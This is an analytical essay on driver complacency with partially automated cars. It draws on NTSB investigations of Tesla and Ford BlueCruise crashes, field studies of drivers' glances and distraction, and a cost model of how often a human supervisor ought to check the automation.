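| Culver City, California, January 2018 | Car hit a parked fire engine at 31 miles an hour; no injuries | Car detected hands on the wheel for 78 seconds in 29 minutes of Autopilot |
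| Mountain View, California, 2018 | Autopilot steered out of the lane and the car hit a barrier; driver died | A game was active on the driver's phone |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Car went under a lorry crossing the road; driver died | Car detected no hands on the wheel in the last 7.7 seconds |

The figures for hands on the wheel are weak evidence of inattention. Autopilot detected hands by the turning force they applied, and a driver can watch the road without turning the wheel, or hold the wheel while reading a message. The car also allowed long periods without detecting hands. According to NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the Culver City car would wait three minutes before its first warning when following another vehicle at motorway speed, and ten minutes in slow traffic. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With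 Automated Vehicle Control Systems* names this sort of design as a contributing factor in the Williston crash, because it let the driver disengage for so long.

The Culver City driver, who survived, thought Autopilot was reliable but said its name was inaccurate because the car didn't fully drive itself. He especially liked using it in carpool lanes, where other cars rarely change lanes. Three or four seconds before the crash, the vehicle in front of him changed lanes to get round the fire engine. Autopilot had nothing to follow, so it sped up towards the 80 miles an hour he had set. Hard braking a full second before impact would probably have stopped the car, but he never braked. A witness saw him apparently looking down at a phone or similar device, while he remembered coffee, a bagel and possibly the radio. The NTSB blamed his inattention, his overreliance on Autopilot and the system's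 design, according to Culver City Observer's *NTSB Issues Report on Tesla Crash with Culver City Fire Engine* (2019).

The Mountain View driver, an Apple engineer called Walter Huang, knew about the Autopilot fault that killed him. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that Autopilot had steered towards the same spot days earlier and that Huang had corrected it. He had told relatives that this had happened there several times. His behaviour is hard to call overtrust, at least for that stretch of road. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, noticing a failure makes people monitor better for a while, but either the effect had worn off or Huang didn't realise he had reached the place. The NTSB thought a phone game had probably distracted him.

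In Delray Beach, the driver had switched on Autopilot's steering only 9.9 seconds before the crash, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. That is far too short for a vigilance decrement to develop. His wife said he had been vigilant when she rode with him. The lorry began to cross at most about four seconds before impact. At 69 miles an hour, even an attentive driver might not have stopped in time, though he would probably have braked. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, but this road had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. The NTSB partly blamed Tesla for letting drivers use the system in conditions it wasn't designed for.

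### A stopped car in San Antonio

Two fatal crashes in 2024 left better evidence because both cars had a camera that tracked the driver's eyes. The cars were Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways as long as they keep watching the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes both crashes.

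At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a partly automated Ford travelling at 74.7 miles an hour hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered away. Nobody knows why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas legal limit.

The road was straight and lit, with little traffic, and the Ford driver had a clear view of the Honda from about 400 metres away, or 12 seconds at his speed. Full braking would have needed roughly the last two seconds, leaving ten to notice the Honda and react. But for much of those 12 seconds the Honda would have looked like slow traffic, because the main clue that a distant car isn't moving is how fast it grows in the driver's view, and that growth is slow at first. A stopped car 12 seconds away takes six seconds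 to look twice as large, then doubles again in three seconds and again in one and a half.

An attentive driver could have avoided the crash, but not easily. The best evidence comes from a woman who reached the Honda shortly before the Ford did. She was driving an ordinary car at 65 to 70 miles an hour and changed lanes just in time. She didn't remember any lights on the Honda, although investigators found that at least some were probably on.

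The Ford's driver was using the car's central screen for directions to a charging station. The car warned him twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. He looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, and looked at it for only about one of the last five. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," and later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

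He could not have counted on the car to stop. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles an hour, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and cause needless braking. The owner's manual didn't mention this. The car also had automatic emergency braking, but Ford told investigators that it didn't expect systems of that generation to react to a stationary car at night and at such a speed.

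The driver had bought the Ford new and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles, so he had probably seen it slow down behind moving traffic many times. A stopped car looks much like a slow one from a distance, so a driver using the similarity heuristic would expect the Ford to handle both. But he said he hardly saw the Honda, so he can't have relied on the Ford to brake for it in particular. At most, he may have felt that this stretch of road was like others where he had looked at the screen without harm.

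### Alcohol, a phone and speeding in Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 am, a 23-year-old woman was using BlueCruise in the same model on a motorway in Philadelphia. She was doing 72 miles an hour through roadworks with a limit of 45. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai had parked behind it to help. The Ford hit the Hyundai and pushed it into the Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota both died. One had been standing beside the cars and the other had been getting out.

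The NTSB estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Her blood also contained the main active chemical in cannabis.

The Ford's software recorded her as looking at the road for the last five seconds, but a picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another driver in the same model look at a phone in that position, the software recorded that driver as looking at the road too. Investigators never got access to her phone, and its records show no call or text at the time, so they concluded only that she had probably been using it.

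The road layout let her see the Hyundai for about five seconds at her speed, or nearly eight at the speed limit. She may have had less time, because another car had just swerved around the stopped vehicles and could have been blocking her view. Investigators couldn't tell whether it was, because her car's module recorded only the last two seconds.

### How secure is the finding of overreliance?

The San Antonio driver overrelied on BlueCruise in the NTSB's sense, because he was mostly looking at a screen instead of monitoring the system. But the NTSB also concluded that his distraction stemmed from overreliance, based on his pattern of glances, the earlier warnings and signs that he understood the system. These are good evidence that he wasn't watching and knew he should be, but weaker evidence that BlueCruise was why he looked away, since people also look at navigation screens while steering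 for themselves.

We can't compare his glances with and without BlueCruise because the Ford's monitoring module saved data only when BlueCruise was on. We can only ask how much more often drivers in general look away when automation is on. If they look away *r* times as often as in manual driving on similar roads, we can attribute a share of 1 − 1/*r* of such lapses to the automation.

| How many times as often drivers look away with automation on (*r*) | Share of lapses due to the automation |
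|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |

Even if automation doubled the rate of long glances at screens, half of the long glances drivers make with it on would have happened anyway. The NTSB cites several studies of everyday driving in which people did other things more often with automation on, so *r* is probably above 1, but an average doesn't show what one man would have done that night without it.

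Sleepiness is a less likely explanation. In the camera's only picture, his left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. But his gaze kept moving between the screen and the road, so he may have been blinking when it was taken, and investigators found no other evidence of fatigue.

The inference is much weaker for Philadelphia. The NTSB attributed the driver's disengagement at least partly to overreliance. It based this on an earlier warning to look at the road and on where she held her phone, a position it thought she had chosen to avoid more warnings. But the investigators couldn't interview her and didn't know how much she had used BlueCruise, so they had little basis for saying she knew how to fool the camera. A driver might also hold a phone at the top of the wheel to keep some of the road in view.

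BlueCruise had been on for less than two minutes since she last switched it on. Ford's data list her eyes as already off the road several seconds before she switched it on, when the car was traveling at about 77 miles an hour. Those readings may be unreliable, because Ford designed the monitoring for use with BlueCruise on.

Alcohol alone could also explain much of what happened. About 30% of US road deaths from 2020 to 2023 were in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver, and drunk drivers also hit stopped cars when driving without automation. But the crash happened on a bend. In an ordinary car she would have had to steer around it herself, and she might have put down her phone to do so.

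The NTSB inferred that the drivers in the Williston, Culver City and Delray Beach crashes were disengaged because they failed to react to obvious hazards. This is reasonable evidence of inattention if they had enough time to react, but it doesn't show whether a driver trusted the car too much or was daydreaming and would have done the same in a car without automation.

### Later crashes and a driver who overrode the system

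The more recent cases involve Teslas using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that the driver must still supervise. In one fatal crash in Texas, NTSB investigators found that the driver had overridden the system with the accelerator, though the crash could easily have been mistaken for another case of complacency. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reported in July that NHTSA was also investigating the crash.

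A driver who presses the accelerator is controlling the car's speed, at least for the moment, and isn't just waiting for the car to act. We can't tell from the override alone whether the driver wanted to go faster or pressed the wrong pedal, or whether the driver was still relying on the car to steer. But someone who knew only that Full Self-Driving had been on could have wrongly blamed a passive, inattentive driver.

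*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 in which a Tesla Model 3 stopped on a motorway and was hit, killing its driver. The first car stopped in the middle of a Florida motorway at about 9:25 pm, and a lorry knocked it into a second lorry. Later that month, a pickup truck hit the other car, which had stopped on a motorway in Arizona just after 3 am. Tesla confirmed in its reports to NHTSA that driver assistance was engaged in both cars, but it had the description of each crash blacked out as confidential business information, along with the software version and whether the car was on a suitable road.

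Without those descriptions, the two crashes could have almost opposite explanations. The automation may have braked for something that wasn't there, or it may have stopped because the driver was no longer responding. The version of Autopilot in the Culver City car would slow to a halt if the driver ignored repeated warnings to hold the wheel. A stop like that would be a response to inattention or illness rather than a fault the driver missed.

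*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reports three further deaths, again using redacted federal records. These cases are evidence that people are still dying in crashes with driver assistance on, but they add almost nothing to what we know about complacency.

### Why crash counts don't give the risk

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the previous 30 seconds, even if the driver had switched it off before the crash. By the end of 2025, according to the NTSB, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, or about 85% of the total. The next highest manufacturer had filed 99, and nine had filed fewer than ten each.

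Tesla's 85% share of the reports can't be read as its share of the crashes, because a manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about, and Tesla's cars automatically send it data that reveal them. Such data were the source of 83% of Tesla's reports. Without the reports that came from automatic data, Tesla has about 415 and all the other manufacturers together have about 330, so its share falls to a little over half. Even this isn't a fair comparison, because some of the crashes Tesla learned about automatically would have come to light anyway.

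Ford's reporting shows how easily a manufacturer can miss a crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Its cars sent the company data, but the data did not include whether the airbags had gone off. If the driver had not posted and the police had not asked the NTSB for help, two crashes that killed three people might never have entered the federal database.

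A crash count also leaves out how far people drove with the system on. Suppose one manufacturer reports all of its crashes, 100 in a billion miles of automated driving. A second reports 10, but it hears about only one crash in about four, and its customers drove 50 million automated miles. The second manufacturer's true total is about 40 crashes, or 0.8 per million miles, which is eight times the first manufacturer's rate of 0.1.

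Nobody can do this calculation for real cars, because manufacturers don't have to publish the mileage. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report it. In March 2026 the NTSB closed that recommendation as unmet and replaced it with requests for automatic crash notification and better data recorders. Those would improve the count of crashes and show what the automation was doing before each one, but they wouldn't supply the mileage.

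### Does partial automation change crash rates?

Tesla has long claimed that Autopilot makes driving safer. In 2019 it told Fortune (2019) that its quarterly data showed drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance. But people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Suppose that cars crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million elsewhere, and that automation makes no difference to either rate. If 90% of automated miles are on motorways but only 30% of manual miles are, the automated rate is 1.2 crashes per million miles and the manual rate is 2.4, so automation appears to halve the risk even though it has no effect.

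Drivers also tend to take over when the road gets difficult, so some of the most dangerous miles count as manual driving. A fair comparison needs similar cars on similar roads.

The best available evidence is a 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. She compared the crash rates of cars that had partial automation with those of the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. The cars were Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. According to the NTSB's summary, partial automation did not lower crash rates after allowing for factors such as headlight quality and visibility, and the institute concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience.

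This comparison avoids much of the problem with Tesla's figures, because it doesn't depend on when drivers choose to switch the system on. But that also makes it less sensitive. If owners used the automation for driving that carried a tenth of their crash risk, and it prevented 30% of crashes while on, their overall crash rate would fall by only 3%. A 30% increase in crashes while the system was on would be just as hard to detect. The study also covers early systems from two manufacturers, so it doesn't show how BlueCruise or Full Self-Driving performs.

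The result makes a large overall safety benefit from those early systems unlikely, but it doesn't show how much complacency they caused. The total number of crashes would be unchanged if steady lane-keeping prevented some crashes while inattentive supervision caused about as many others, or if the automation rarely prevented or caused crashes.

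## How does drivers' attention change in everyday use?

Crash investigations cover only trips that ended in a crash, so researchers also study ordinary driving. They fit cars with cameras, record drivers for anywhere from an hour to a year, and compare their behaviour with the automation on and off.

Usually one camera films the driver, another the road, and another the instrument panel, which shows whether the automation is on. Trained coders note from the video when the driver looks away, picks up a phone or lets go of the wheel. Comparing each person's automated driving with their own manual driving helps account for habits, such as eating at the wheel, that they have in both conditions. But drivers choose when to switch the automation on, so the roads and traffic may still differ.

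### A month in a borrowed Volvo

For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Drivers could use Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed, or adaptive cruise control, which only controls speed. They counted as disengaged if they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, Pilot Assist made little or no difference to disengagement at first, but after a month drivers were more than twice as likely to disengage with it on as they had been at the start. With adaptive cruise control, they disengaged no more than in manual driving, so automating steering may contribute more to disengagement than automating speed control.

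The follow-up study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers and about 140 hours on motorways and similar roads. This time the coders also counted eating, drinking and grooming. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on any of these activities or handling electronics.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
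|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Drivers in Groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but later did more than three times as much non-driving activity. Drivers in Group C spent about a third of their Pilot Assist time on non-driving activities from the beginning.

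The last column is a reason to be cautious about the growth in groups A and B. Group B's 24.7% comes from 36 minutes of driving, which is about nine minutes of activity, almost all of it eating, grooming and the like. One driver's long meal could account for much of it. Group A's figure amounts to about eleven minutes. Group C's high level is much better established because it comes from 26 hours of Pilot Assist over the month, but group C didn't show the growth.

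The averages could also have risen without any driver becoming less attentive. Suppose a cautious driver does other things 5% of the time, a relaxed one does them 25% of the time, and the cautious driver accounts for three-quarters of the automated hours in the first fortnight. The average is then 10%. If the cautious driver stops using the system, the average rises to 25%. Groups A and B did use Pilot Assist much less in the second fortnight.

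To explain why group C was so different, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest in the published version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, that people who spend a lot of time on roads where the system works well may relax sooner. But group C's cars also had newer software, and its training had stressed the benefits of the automation, while the other groups' training had stressed the limits. Singer and colleagues found that training that stresses the benefits makes people overconfident.

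The camera filmed from above and the coders recorded what drivers did with their hands, so these percentages don't measure where people looked. Over the whole month, group C spent 9% of its driving time holding a phone but only 0.5% manipulating one. A driver with a phone in one hand may be watching the road, although she'll be slower to take the wheel with that hand.

### Where Tesla drivers look

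In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) coded the glances of ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy motorway, using Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel, presumably in part to check on Autopilot. Their single glances away from the road and their longest runs of such glances both lasted longer with Autopilot on.

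*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando et al., 2021) examined 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off for no urgent reason. While Autopilot was on, 22% of glances down or at the central screen lasted more than two seconds. The figure for manual driving was 4%, according to Cars.com's *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*. Drivers also made fewer driving-related glances with Autopilot on, such as looks in the mirrors, but their glances at the road were about as long as in manual driving.

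Drivers sometimes look away from the road for a while even in ordinary cars. In *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, researchers filmed sixteen Tesla owners who used Autopilot daily. Over three days, the owners' glances away from the road were somewhat like those of people tuning a radio while driving manually, but much more variable. Whether the owners were looking at the road was unrelated to whether their hands were on the wheel.

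This last result matters for *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?*, the Southampton video study by Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, which reported complacency and overtrust without tracking drivers' eyes. Twelve people each drove a Tesla on public roads in Warwickshire for about 40 minutes, with a safety driver beside them. Eleven drove hands-free for at least a minute, long enough for the car to tell them to hold the wheel, which it did 20 times.

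Banks and colleagues put the hands-free time at 21.75 minutes out of about eight hours. That seems to be a minimum, because it equals the total time before the warnings (20 × 60 seconds, plus 7 × 15 seconds for those that escalated), which would leave out shorter spells without hands on the wheel.

But the coders saw only three cases of drivers doing something unrelated to driving, and two people accounted for all three. One drank coffee for about ten seconds with no hands on the wheel. Another driver went 77 seconds without touching the wheel but seemed to be watching the scene outside, and so may have missed the dashboard message. Four drivers were at some point wrong about whether Autopilot was on, which is a failure to supervise the car even if they were watching the road.

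The researchers were also studying handovers and prompted drivers to give up and take back control, which probably kept the drivers more alert than usual. On the other hand, 40 minutes is very little time to become complacent, and one driver was already saying that "it is so easy to get used to this".

### Drivers who stayed watchful

The best-known evidence on the other side is from Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* examined whether drivers had kept "functional vigilance", the ability to notice critical signals and to judge when to drive and when to let the car do it. The data covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot. The researchers reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found about 8,700 "tricky situations". According to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, drivers had anticipated the problem in 90.6% of these situations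 and responded quickly in another 4.5%. There were no slow responses or missed hazards.

Chance is unlikely to explain 8,700 cases without a miss. But the researchers drew those cases from times when Autopilot disengaged. A driver who doesn't notice a hazard doesn't switch Autopilot off, so the data include the miss only if Autopilot disengages for some other reason.

The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* criticizes MIT's choice of drivers. MIT screened the people who borrowed its cars and gave them more training than a buyer gets. It recruited owners partly through online forums, where many people are Tesla fans and some own Tesla shares. These owners knew they were being filmed and may have wanted Autopilot to look safe.

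Still, these drivers intervened early thousands of times. They also met a tricky situation about once every 13 miles on Autopilot, which must have reminded them that the car needed watching. If Parasuraman and Manzey's model is right, the drivers' vigilance would fade as the software improved and these reminders became rarer.

The newest field data come from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, for which Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 models of car. They analysed 6,206 in which the driver wasn't simply turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. But pressing the brake often switches the system off, and the typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, so this is weak evidence of anticipation.

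The timing of takeovers is better evidence that drivers were watching. Wang and Zhou modeled how people brake behind another car, and found that drivers were more likely to take over when their own car was closing in faster than the model would have. Drivers were apparently noticing when the automation braked later than they liked, although comparing the car with the model improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly.

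Taking over didn't end the danger at once. Time to collision is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5% of 2,031 cases where the gap was still closing at the handover, the lowest time to collision came in the five seconds after the handover rather than the five seconds before. That would happen even with an attentive driver. If a gap of 40 metres is closing at 10 metres a second, the time to collision is four seconds, and it falls to three a second later if the brakes haven't yet taken effect.

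A driver who waits must also brake harder. The time to collision starts to rise again only when the car's deceleration relative to the car ahead exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap. In this example, that threshold is 2.5 metres per second squared at first and 3.3 a second later.

Some drivers took over late. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases and found 323 in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. After the driver took over, the time to collision fell below two seconds in 40% of those 323 cases. The recordings don't show the driver's face, so we can't tell which drivers had been looking away. Like the MIT data, they include only cases in which the driver took over.

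### Automation or easier roads?

The choice of road can distort comparisons of drivers' attention with and without automation, just as it distorts Tesla's crash figures. If drivers use automation mostly on easy roads, they may look away more when it is on only because looking away is safer on those roads.

Matching the samples is one way to deal with this. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, used recordings of 50 owners over a year and 120 people who each borrowed a car for four weeks. For the owners, they paired each stretch of automated driving with a manual one by the same person, on the same day of the week and at a similar time and speed. Owners made errors of judgement, probably mostly speeding, in 11% of the automated stretches and 17.5% of the manual ones. The borrowers, whose stretches weren't matched, sped more with the automation on.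 The two groups differed in other ways, so matching may not explain the opposite results, but neither result would have been safe to generalize from alone.

A stronger method is for researchers to decide when drivers can use the automation. In an experiment around Salt Lake City, 30 commuters drove partly automated cars for six to eight weeks, and the researchers told them not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week. Coders then watched video of the drives with tape over the part of the screen that showed whether the automation was on.

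Drivers texted more and looked more tired with automation on than when they chose to drive manually. But compared with days when they had to drive manually, the only clear difference with automation on was that they listened to the radio more. They used automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, so easier driving conditions may explain much of its apparent effect.

Drivers handled their phones more as the weeks went by, with or without automation. Reagan's groups A and C also did more non-driving tasks during manual driving in the second two weeks. People may simply get used to a borrowed car or its cameras. However, the Salt Lake City cars gave more and more warnings about inattention or slack steering over the weeks, so drivers may still have been supervising the automation less closely.

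I trust this experiment's comparison more than the others', but with 30 drivers it could have missed a moderate effect. It also can't rule out a large effect in people who aren't taking part in a study. Unlike the glance studies, it didn't measure how long each glance lasted, and a driver can send as many texts as before while taking longer looks at the screen.

### What does a longer glance prove?

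CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns* (2021) points out that the glances Morando and colleagues recorded don't necessarily mean the drivers were inattentive. A driver steering by hand starts to drift if she reads a screen for three seconds. If the car is keeping itself in the lane, that risk is much smaller, and it may be reasonable for her to look for longer.

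*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) compares a model of a driver who divides attention optimally with eye-tracking data from more than 100 Mercedes test cars. The model slightly overestimated how long people looked at things inside the car with lane centring on, and underestimated it with lane centring off. Lane centring therefore changed drivers' glances less than the model predicted. However, a glance that is short enough to stay in the lane can still be too long to notice a stopped lorry.

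Looking away is complacency only if the driver monitors less than the situation requires, and the share of time spent looking away is a poor measure of whether this is so. Suppose noticing a hazard helps only within three seconds of its appearance, and two drivers each look away 20% of the time. One looks away for one second in every five and misses nothing. The other looks away for ten seconds in every fifty and misses any hazard that appears in the first seven of those ten, which is 14% of all hazards. This is why the unusually long glances that Gaspar and Carney found are more worrying than a small rise in the average.

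Even this calculation favors the first driver, because it assumes that one look at the road is enough. The NTSB warned after the San Antonio crash that glances away can add up when a driver looks back only briefly between them. A driver may need to watch a distant car for a while to notice that it has stopped.

### The first minute, the first month and after

Some of the change happens as soon as the automation comes on. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando's team watched sixteen Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways. Immediately after they switched on Autopilot, glances down and at the central screen rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. A vigilance decrement would take longer to develop, so these owners, who already knew Autopilot, had probably learned on earlier trips that they could relax when it was on.

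The evidence on how attention changes over the first weeks is mixed. Reagan's groups A and B seem to have started carefully and then relaxed, while group C relaxed almost at once. Drivers also learn within a month how much inattention their car allows, as IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes.

Very little is known about how drivers' attention changes over months or years. Dunn and colleagues suggest that drivers first learn what the system can do and later become more willing to turn their attention elsewhere. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from comparing long-term owners with short-term borrowers, who were different people in different cars. People who buy a car with automation may have been more inclined to use their phones from the start. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same owners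 from the day they collect the car.

In remarks quoted by The Drive, Elon Musk said that serious Autopilot accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. But experienced users probably do most of the driving on Autopilot, so they would have most of the accidents even if experience did not affect their risk.

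## Is complacency a failing of the operator or a reasonable response?

Musk's remark about complacent Autopilot users may explain their accidents or only relabel them. Researchers have argued about this for more than twenty years, and prosecutors and juries face a similar problem when they decide what an inattentive supervisor did wrong.

### An explanation or a label?

The dispute began when Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, criticized the practice of designing automation from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argued that automation changes how people work, so designers can't hand some tasks to a machine and expect the rest to stay the same. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, then criticized the field's vocabulary, using complacency as their main example.

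A folk model is a commonsense explanation of behavior, such as saying that someone lost his keys because he is absent-minded. Dekker and Hollnagel complained that these models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things researchers can measure. They also thought that no observation could disprove such a model, and that people easily extend it to situations it was never meant to cover.

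Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, borrows an example of circular reasoning from John Flach. An investigator says a pilot lost track of the situation because he was complacent, and her evidence of this is that he lost track of the situation.

British rail investigators have used the word "complacency" very broadly, applying it to track workers who were not supervising automation. According to Aerossurance, they classed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the track worker accidents and incidents they examined, going back to 2005. In a 2015 near miss close to Doncaster, a team walked back from lunch along a line open to trains because they had walked along it earlier without trouble. The team agreed that complacency was a factor, but the earlier walk explains their decision just as well.

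In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics by defending the concepts of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them), mental workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from how well someone performs. They also rejected the claim that these concepts cannot be proved wrong. They did not set out to defend complacency, so that concept could remain in doubt even if their reply succeeded completely.

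The critics are right about many explanations of single accidents, and about any definition that counts every missed failure as complacency. Their case against the experiments is weaker. In the 1993 cockpit study, Parasuraman's team set the automation's reliability beforehand, and the participants with steady automation could have caught just as many failures as the others. They caught fewer, which is a real finding whatever we call it. Defining complacency as too little checking also makes the claim testable, because an eye tracker might show that people look at steady automation as often as at any other kind.

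Dekker later objected on ethical grounds. He describes a criminal case in which prosecutors said that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent, and he points out that in hindsight anyone can list things the operator didn't know. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, summarise Mica Endsley's reply that using the concept doesn't mean blaming the operator. Prosecutors could have called the operator careless without using such terms. Misuse in court is a good reason to be careful with them, but it doesn't show that they are empty.

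Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, prefers to talk about how people perceive risk and how much they tolerate, rather than complacency. Her proposal, which Aerossurance describes, distinguishes a driver who doesn't realise the car might fail from one who does and looks away anyway. The first driver needs better information, which might not help the second.

### How often should a supervisor look?

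Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can call a supervisor complacent without working out how often the supervisor should look. A person with several things to watch can't look at them all at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. A supervisor would be complacent only if they looked less often than the best possible supervisor would. Moray and Inagaki also objected that calling operators complacent blames them, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

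A simple case shows what the best rate of looking depends on. Suppose each look involves a loss of *c*, in effort or in whatever else the supervisor could be doing. Failures arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each leaves a window of length *W* in which a look will catch it. A missed failure causes a loss of *M*. The supervisor looks at regular intervals of length *T*.

If *T* is no longer than *W*, the supervisor catches every failure, and looking more often than once every *W* only adds to the cost. If *T* is longer than *W*, the supervisor catches a share *W*/*T* of the failures, and the average cost per unit of time is

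*c*/*T* + λ*M*(1 − *W*/*T*) = λ*M* + (*c* − λ*MW*)/*T*

The quantity λ*MW* is the expected loss that one look prevents. If it is greater than *c*, the total loss rises as the gaps between looks get longer, so the best policy is to look once every *W*. If it is less than *c*, each look adds more loss than it prevents, so the best policy is never to look.

The best policy is therefore to check either constantly or not at all. As automation becomes more reliable, λ falls, and at some point the best policy switches from constant checking to none.

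### Cheap for the driver, expensive for everyone else

Suppose that *W* is three seconds for a car and that a missed failure does $1 million of harm. A driver who looks every three seconds looks 1,200 times an hour. If the driver would pay $20 to be spared an hour of this, each look costs about 1.7 cents. Checking is worthwhile if missed failures would do more than $20 of harm an hour on average, which would take more than one dangerous failure per 50,000 hours.

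But the driver doesn't bear the whole $1 million. Insurance covers part of it, and other people may suffer most of the rest. In the Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, everyone who died was outside the automated car. The table assumes that only $100,000 of the loss falls on the driver.

| How often the automation fails dangerously | Hourly loss to everyone if nobody checks | Hourly loss to the driver if nobody checks | Is checking worth $20 an hour? |
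|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 hours | $1,000 | $100 | Yes, even for the driver alone |
| Once in 20,000 hours | $50 | $5 | Yes for society, no for the driver |
| Once in 200,000 hours | $5 | $0.50 | No |

In the middle row, a driver who never looks is doing what is best for her but putting everyone else at risk. Economists would see the same problem in a factory that pollutes a river. Her behaviour is rational in a narrow sense, but that doesn't make it acceptable to other people on the road.

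Even a supervisor who accepts society's costs will miss failures, because people don't look at regular intervals. If looks come at random at an average rate *r*, the chance of missing a failure is exp(−*rW*). When λ*MW* is greater than *c*, the total cost is lowest at *r* = ln(λ*MW*/*c*)/*W*, and the supervisor then misses a share *c*/(λ*MW*) of the failures. With one failure in 20,000 hours and the full $1 million at stake, the ideal supervisor looks every 3.3 seconds on average and still misses 40% of failures, so a single miss is poor evidence of complacency.

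### Nobody knows the failure rate

All of this assumes that someone knows λ. To be 95% confident that a car fails dangerously less than once in 50,000 hours, a driver would need about 150,000 hours without such a failure, or 500 years of driving at 300 hours a year.

A manufacturer could collect 150,000 hours of driving from 500 owners in a year, but that record, like Uber's on its Tempe route, would reflect the drivers' interventions as well as the car's reliability. The value of λ also changes with software updates and from road to road, so a driver who judges a road by its similarity to others is only guessing at λ.

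Green asks in *Death By Uber 4* how many uneventful laps Vasquez would have needed before the NTSB considered her trust in the car justified. The answer depends on the costs, though Green thinks there is none. With the invented figures above, she would have needed several hundred thousand laps. Seventy-two clean laps are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 24. She could reasonably have believed that the next lap would probably go well, but she had far too little evidence to conclude that nobody needed to watch.

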